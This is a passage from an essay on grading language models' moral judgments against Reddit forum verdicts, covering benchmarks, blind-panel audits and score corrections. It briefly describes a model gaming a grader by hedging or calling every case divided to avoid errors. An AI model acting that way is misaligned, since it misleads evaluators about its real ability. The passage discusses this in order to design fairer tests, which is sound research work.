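Kilov and colleagues broke moral reasoning into five tasks: spotting the facts that matter, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgment and recognising what else one would need to know. In their first experiment, 590 people compared answers to 12 published scenarios without verdict labels. No model's answers did worse than the human ones on any task, and GPT-4o's did better on four of the five. Its largest advantage, in spotting relevant facts, amounts to winning about 58% of comparisons with the human answer. In the second experiment, the researchers wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant facts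 among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. Forum posts are more like the second set because they tell long stories with stray details.

For *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote a checklist for each of 1,000 moral cases, with 23,018 weighted criteria in total, and an AI judge decides whether a model's answer meets each criterion. But a checklist is another answer key, and the experts who write it can make mistakes. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) found that 44% of the human-written checklists broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

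Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write checklists. Three leading models' checklists contained 84% to 89% of what the experts had listed, although the same models' ordinary answers had scored only 68% to 72%. A model may therefore leave out a consideration that it could have listed, so a grader who suspects an oversight should ask the model about it. But a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters reached 81%, so the high coverage may not mean much. Perhaps any long list of sensible points will cover most of an expert's list.

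Another objection is that a model can produce good reasons without being guided by them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes this as the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates moral reasoning but has no stable commitments behind it. This matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust the model with the next case, but hardly at all when deciding whether one particular disagreement is justified, because the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on its source.

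Having people read thousands of arguments is expensive, so researchers often use another model instead. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares this to students marking each other's homework, since nobody has established that the marking model is any good at the subject.

### Credit for asking, or for saying that people disagree

Many tests force a model to choose between two verdicts, although the forum also allows INFO. Kilov and colleagues argue that a model that always gives a verdict can do well on such tests and still fail in real situations, where important facts are often missing. When votes on a post are evenly split, the most accurate answer may be that reasonable people disagree.

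*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can hold back in this way. Its No-Consensus Benchmark has about 900 questions on which people are likely to disagree, from moral dilemmas and social customs to unsolved scientific problems, and includes 100 r/AmITheAsshole posts with evenly split verdicts. The researchers tested five models that are now old. They always gave the models the option of a neutral answer or a tie, because GPT-4o rarely chose neutrality on its own in an early trial.

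The models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions directly, but they were much more likely to pick a winner when they had to judge two short arguments, one for each side. They also took sides more often when two copies of a model debated the question and a third judged the debate.

Picking a winner isn't always a mistake, since one side's argument may have been better written, and the researchers found that the models responded to the quality of reasoning and presentation. Readers may also be less divided on some of the forum posts than the verdicts suggest. The benchmark accepts posts with as few as ten verdicts, and even if readers would split 70 to 30, ten random verdicts would divide evenly about 10% of the time. Still, the results are a reason not to let an AI judge decide whether another model's disagreement is justified, because the judge is likely to choose a side even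 when there is no consensus.

The main danger in crediting neutral answers is that a model can avoid errors by never committing itself. Cheng and colleagues count excessive hedging as a form of sycophancy. A grader can prevent this by attaching conditions to the credit. When a model asks for information, the grader can write two versions of the post, one for each possible answer to the model's question, and show them to separate panels. The model gets credit if the panels reach different verdicts, because that shows the missing information mattered. In the case of the daughter who moved out, one version would say that her parents had agreed to the move, and the other that they had found her bedroom empty.

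A model can earn credit for calling a post divided only if the private panel splits within limits fixed beforehand, for example 40% to 60%. If one post in ten is that divided, a model that calls every post divided will score 10%.

### Checking agreements as well as disagreements

A grader can estimate how much existing verdict labels distort a model's score without judging every post again. Suppose a model matches 800 of 1,000 two-way labels, for a raw score of 80%. The grader gives a blind panel random samples of the agreements and the disagreements. The panel upholds the model in 40% of the sampled disagreements and rejects the answer shared by the model and the forum in 5% of the sampled agreements.

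| Group | Posts | Share on which the panel upholds the model | Estimated correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the label | 800 | 95% | 760 |
| Model disagrees with the label | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| All posts | 1,000 | 84% | 840 |

If *a* is the raw agreement rate, *e* the share of agreements that the panel rejects and *u* the share of disagreements in which it upholds the model, the corrected score is

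*a* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

Here that is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 84%. A grader who checked only the disagreements would add 80 correct answers to the original 800 and report 88%. This check can only raise the score, because the grader looks for the crowd's mistakes only where the model disagreed with the crowd. A model trained on Reddit is likely to share some of the crowd's mistakes, and the check would miss those.

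The same figures also give a score for the forum. The panel upholds the forum's label on 760 of the agreements and on the other 120 disagreements, for a score of 88%. (This matches the score from the one-sided check only by coincidence.) So the forum judged these posts better than the model did, even though 80 of the model's disagreements were justified. Both get the same credit for the agreements, so a model outperforms the crowd only if the panel upholds it in more than half of the disagreements.

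With 100 posts sampled from each group, the 84% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Most of that uncertainty comes from the agreements, because each sampled agreement represents eight posts and each sampled disagreement only two. Extra effort is therefore better spent on the agreements, which a grader would be tempted to skip.

The panel's mistakes can matter even more. Suppose every shared answer was correct, but the panel's majority goes wrong on a random 5% of posts. The panel would then reject 5% of the shared answers, as in the example, and the model's true score would be about 88%. Giving some of the posts to a second panel would show how much of the 5% is chance, but not whether the two panels share a bias.

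*SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell good research ideas from bad ones, makes a similar comparison. It scores the same predictions against two sets of labels, one derived from a machine-learning conference and the other from new judgments by experts who read only the proposals. Because the predictions stay the same, any difference in score must come from the labels. The paper also reports scores for the proposals on which both sets agree. A score like that for moral verdicts would be easy to trust, but it would leave out every case in which the crowd may have been wrong.

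### Preventing "justified" from becoming an excuse

A developer whose model scores 80% has an interest in calling the other 20% justified, and it can easily cheat if it also runs the audit. It could send the panel only the 50 disagreements in which the model looks best, win 35 of them and apply that 70% win rate to all 200 disagreements. The corrected score would then be 94%, even without checking the agreements. Running the audit five times and publishing the best result would add about 2 points on average through luck alone.

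Random sampling by an outsider prevents the selection, and a public plan makes the repeats harder to hide. The plan should fix the panel's size and membership, the majority it needs, how ties are treated and the number of audits. Models often change their verdicts, so the plan should also set how many times a model must repeat an answer before it counts as the model's view.

The panel also must not know the source of each answer. The safest way is for the panel to judge each post without seeing the model's verdict or the forum's. Posts on which the two agree should be shuffled together with posts on which they disagree, so that nobody can guess which are in dispute. If the panel later reads the reasons for each verdict, someone should first rewrite them in the same style and at the same length, since forum slang and a chatbot's polite paragraphs are easy to recognise.

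The developer should publish the raw score next to the corrected one, along with the results for both samples. A reader who distrusts the panel can then use the raw 80% instead of the corrected 84%. If the test is meant to measure how well a model predicts the forum, the raw score needs no correction.

These rules make cheating hard, but the panel can still be wrong. A developer who follows all of them is assuming that the panel's majority judges better than the forum's.

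### Whether a majority can settle a moral question

Some people hold that a community's shared expectations make everyday conduct right or wrong. If nearly everyone in a town thinks guests should ask before bringing a friend to dinner, a guest there who doesn't ask has behaved badly. On this view, a large enough majority settles the question, and a panel has more authority than the forum only if it represents the relevant community better. But somebody has to decide which community is relevant. The view also implies that the first person to object to an accepted cruelty was mistaken until enough others agreed.

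Others think the right answer doesn't depend on the vote, and treat a majority as evidence of what that answer is. Condorcet's reasoning then implies that if a panel's members are better than chance, their independent votes are stronger evidence than the same number of votes from people who followed one another.

Critics object to majority rule on grounds of truth and fairness. Kilov and colleagues use their comparison with arithmetic to point out that a majority can be wrong. Gordon and colleagues worry about fairness. They draw on the political criticism that majority rule tends to shut out minority views, and note that governments use devices such as a second legislative chamber to limit this. A comment that most annotators find harmless may still be abusive to the few people it targets, and counting everyone's vote equally could hide that.

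A grader can use standards other than agreement with the majority. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes measuring the structure of a model's moral judgments without comparing them to people's, and it describes related work that tests whether a justification survives criticism. A grader can also tell a model the same quarrel from each side and check whether the verdicts match. But consistency is not enough, because a model that always sided with the richer person would give matching verdicts and could defend its principle at length.

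A blind panel is better evidence than a forum thread because it avoids some known distortions, but a bare majority of the panel is a weak reason to overrule a good argument. As a practical compromise, the grader can have the panel vote in private, show it the reasons for both verdicts without vote counts, and have it vote again. If many members then switch to the model's side, the first majority may have overlooked something, but those members may also have been persuaded by fluent writing, so the grader should report both votes.

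### When experts write the labels

Replacing the crowd with experts doesn't remove these difficulties, as a test from another field shows. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The team argues that for tasks nobody can verify, human judgment has to serve as the correct answer, and that the best approach is to look for cases where people agree.

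Ten researchers scored proposals that another Claude model had written. They worked alone at first, and their preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among the revised judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, each labelled according to one researcher's opinion.

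The discussions help explain why experts disagree. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Talking can correct a misreading, but two experts who weigh those criteria differently may both be reasonable. Discussion can also spread one person's mistake to the other, so the team measured agreement with researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion.

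The 60% and 77% figures measure agreement with the labels, some of which may be wrong. As a rough illustration, suppose the person who wrote the label and the person who checked it are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. To agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time, so about 13% of the labels are wrong. A perfect judge would score about 87% on this test, and a model that scores 60% would be right about 64% of the time. The wrong labels would therefore shrink the measured gap between the model and the researchers from about 23 points to 17. If the researchers shared a bias, though, their agreement would overstate their accuracy, and a model without that bias would lose points for correct answers.

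Some of the model's disagreements may come from answering a different question. Each proposal responded to a prompt, and the researchers had instructions not to focus on how well it addressed that prompt, but the models often focused on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it scored only about 23% on the other 18 pairs. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model was probably applying a different standard quite consistently.

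The numbers are also uncertain. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Another measure of human agreement gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal. A member of the team accepted that a fairer conclusion would compare the models with pairs of researchers who had talked, since the models had no such discussion.

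It isn't clear who the experts are on a quarrel over a broken promise to a parent. Professional philosophers are one candidate, but they wrote the *MoReBench* checklists, and Zhu and Lazar found that nearly half of those checklists broke the benchmark's own rule.
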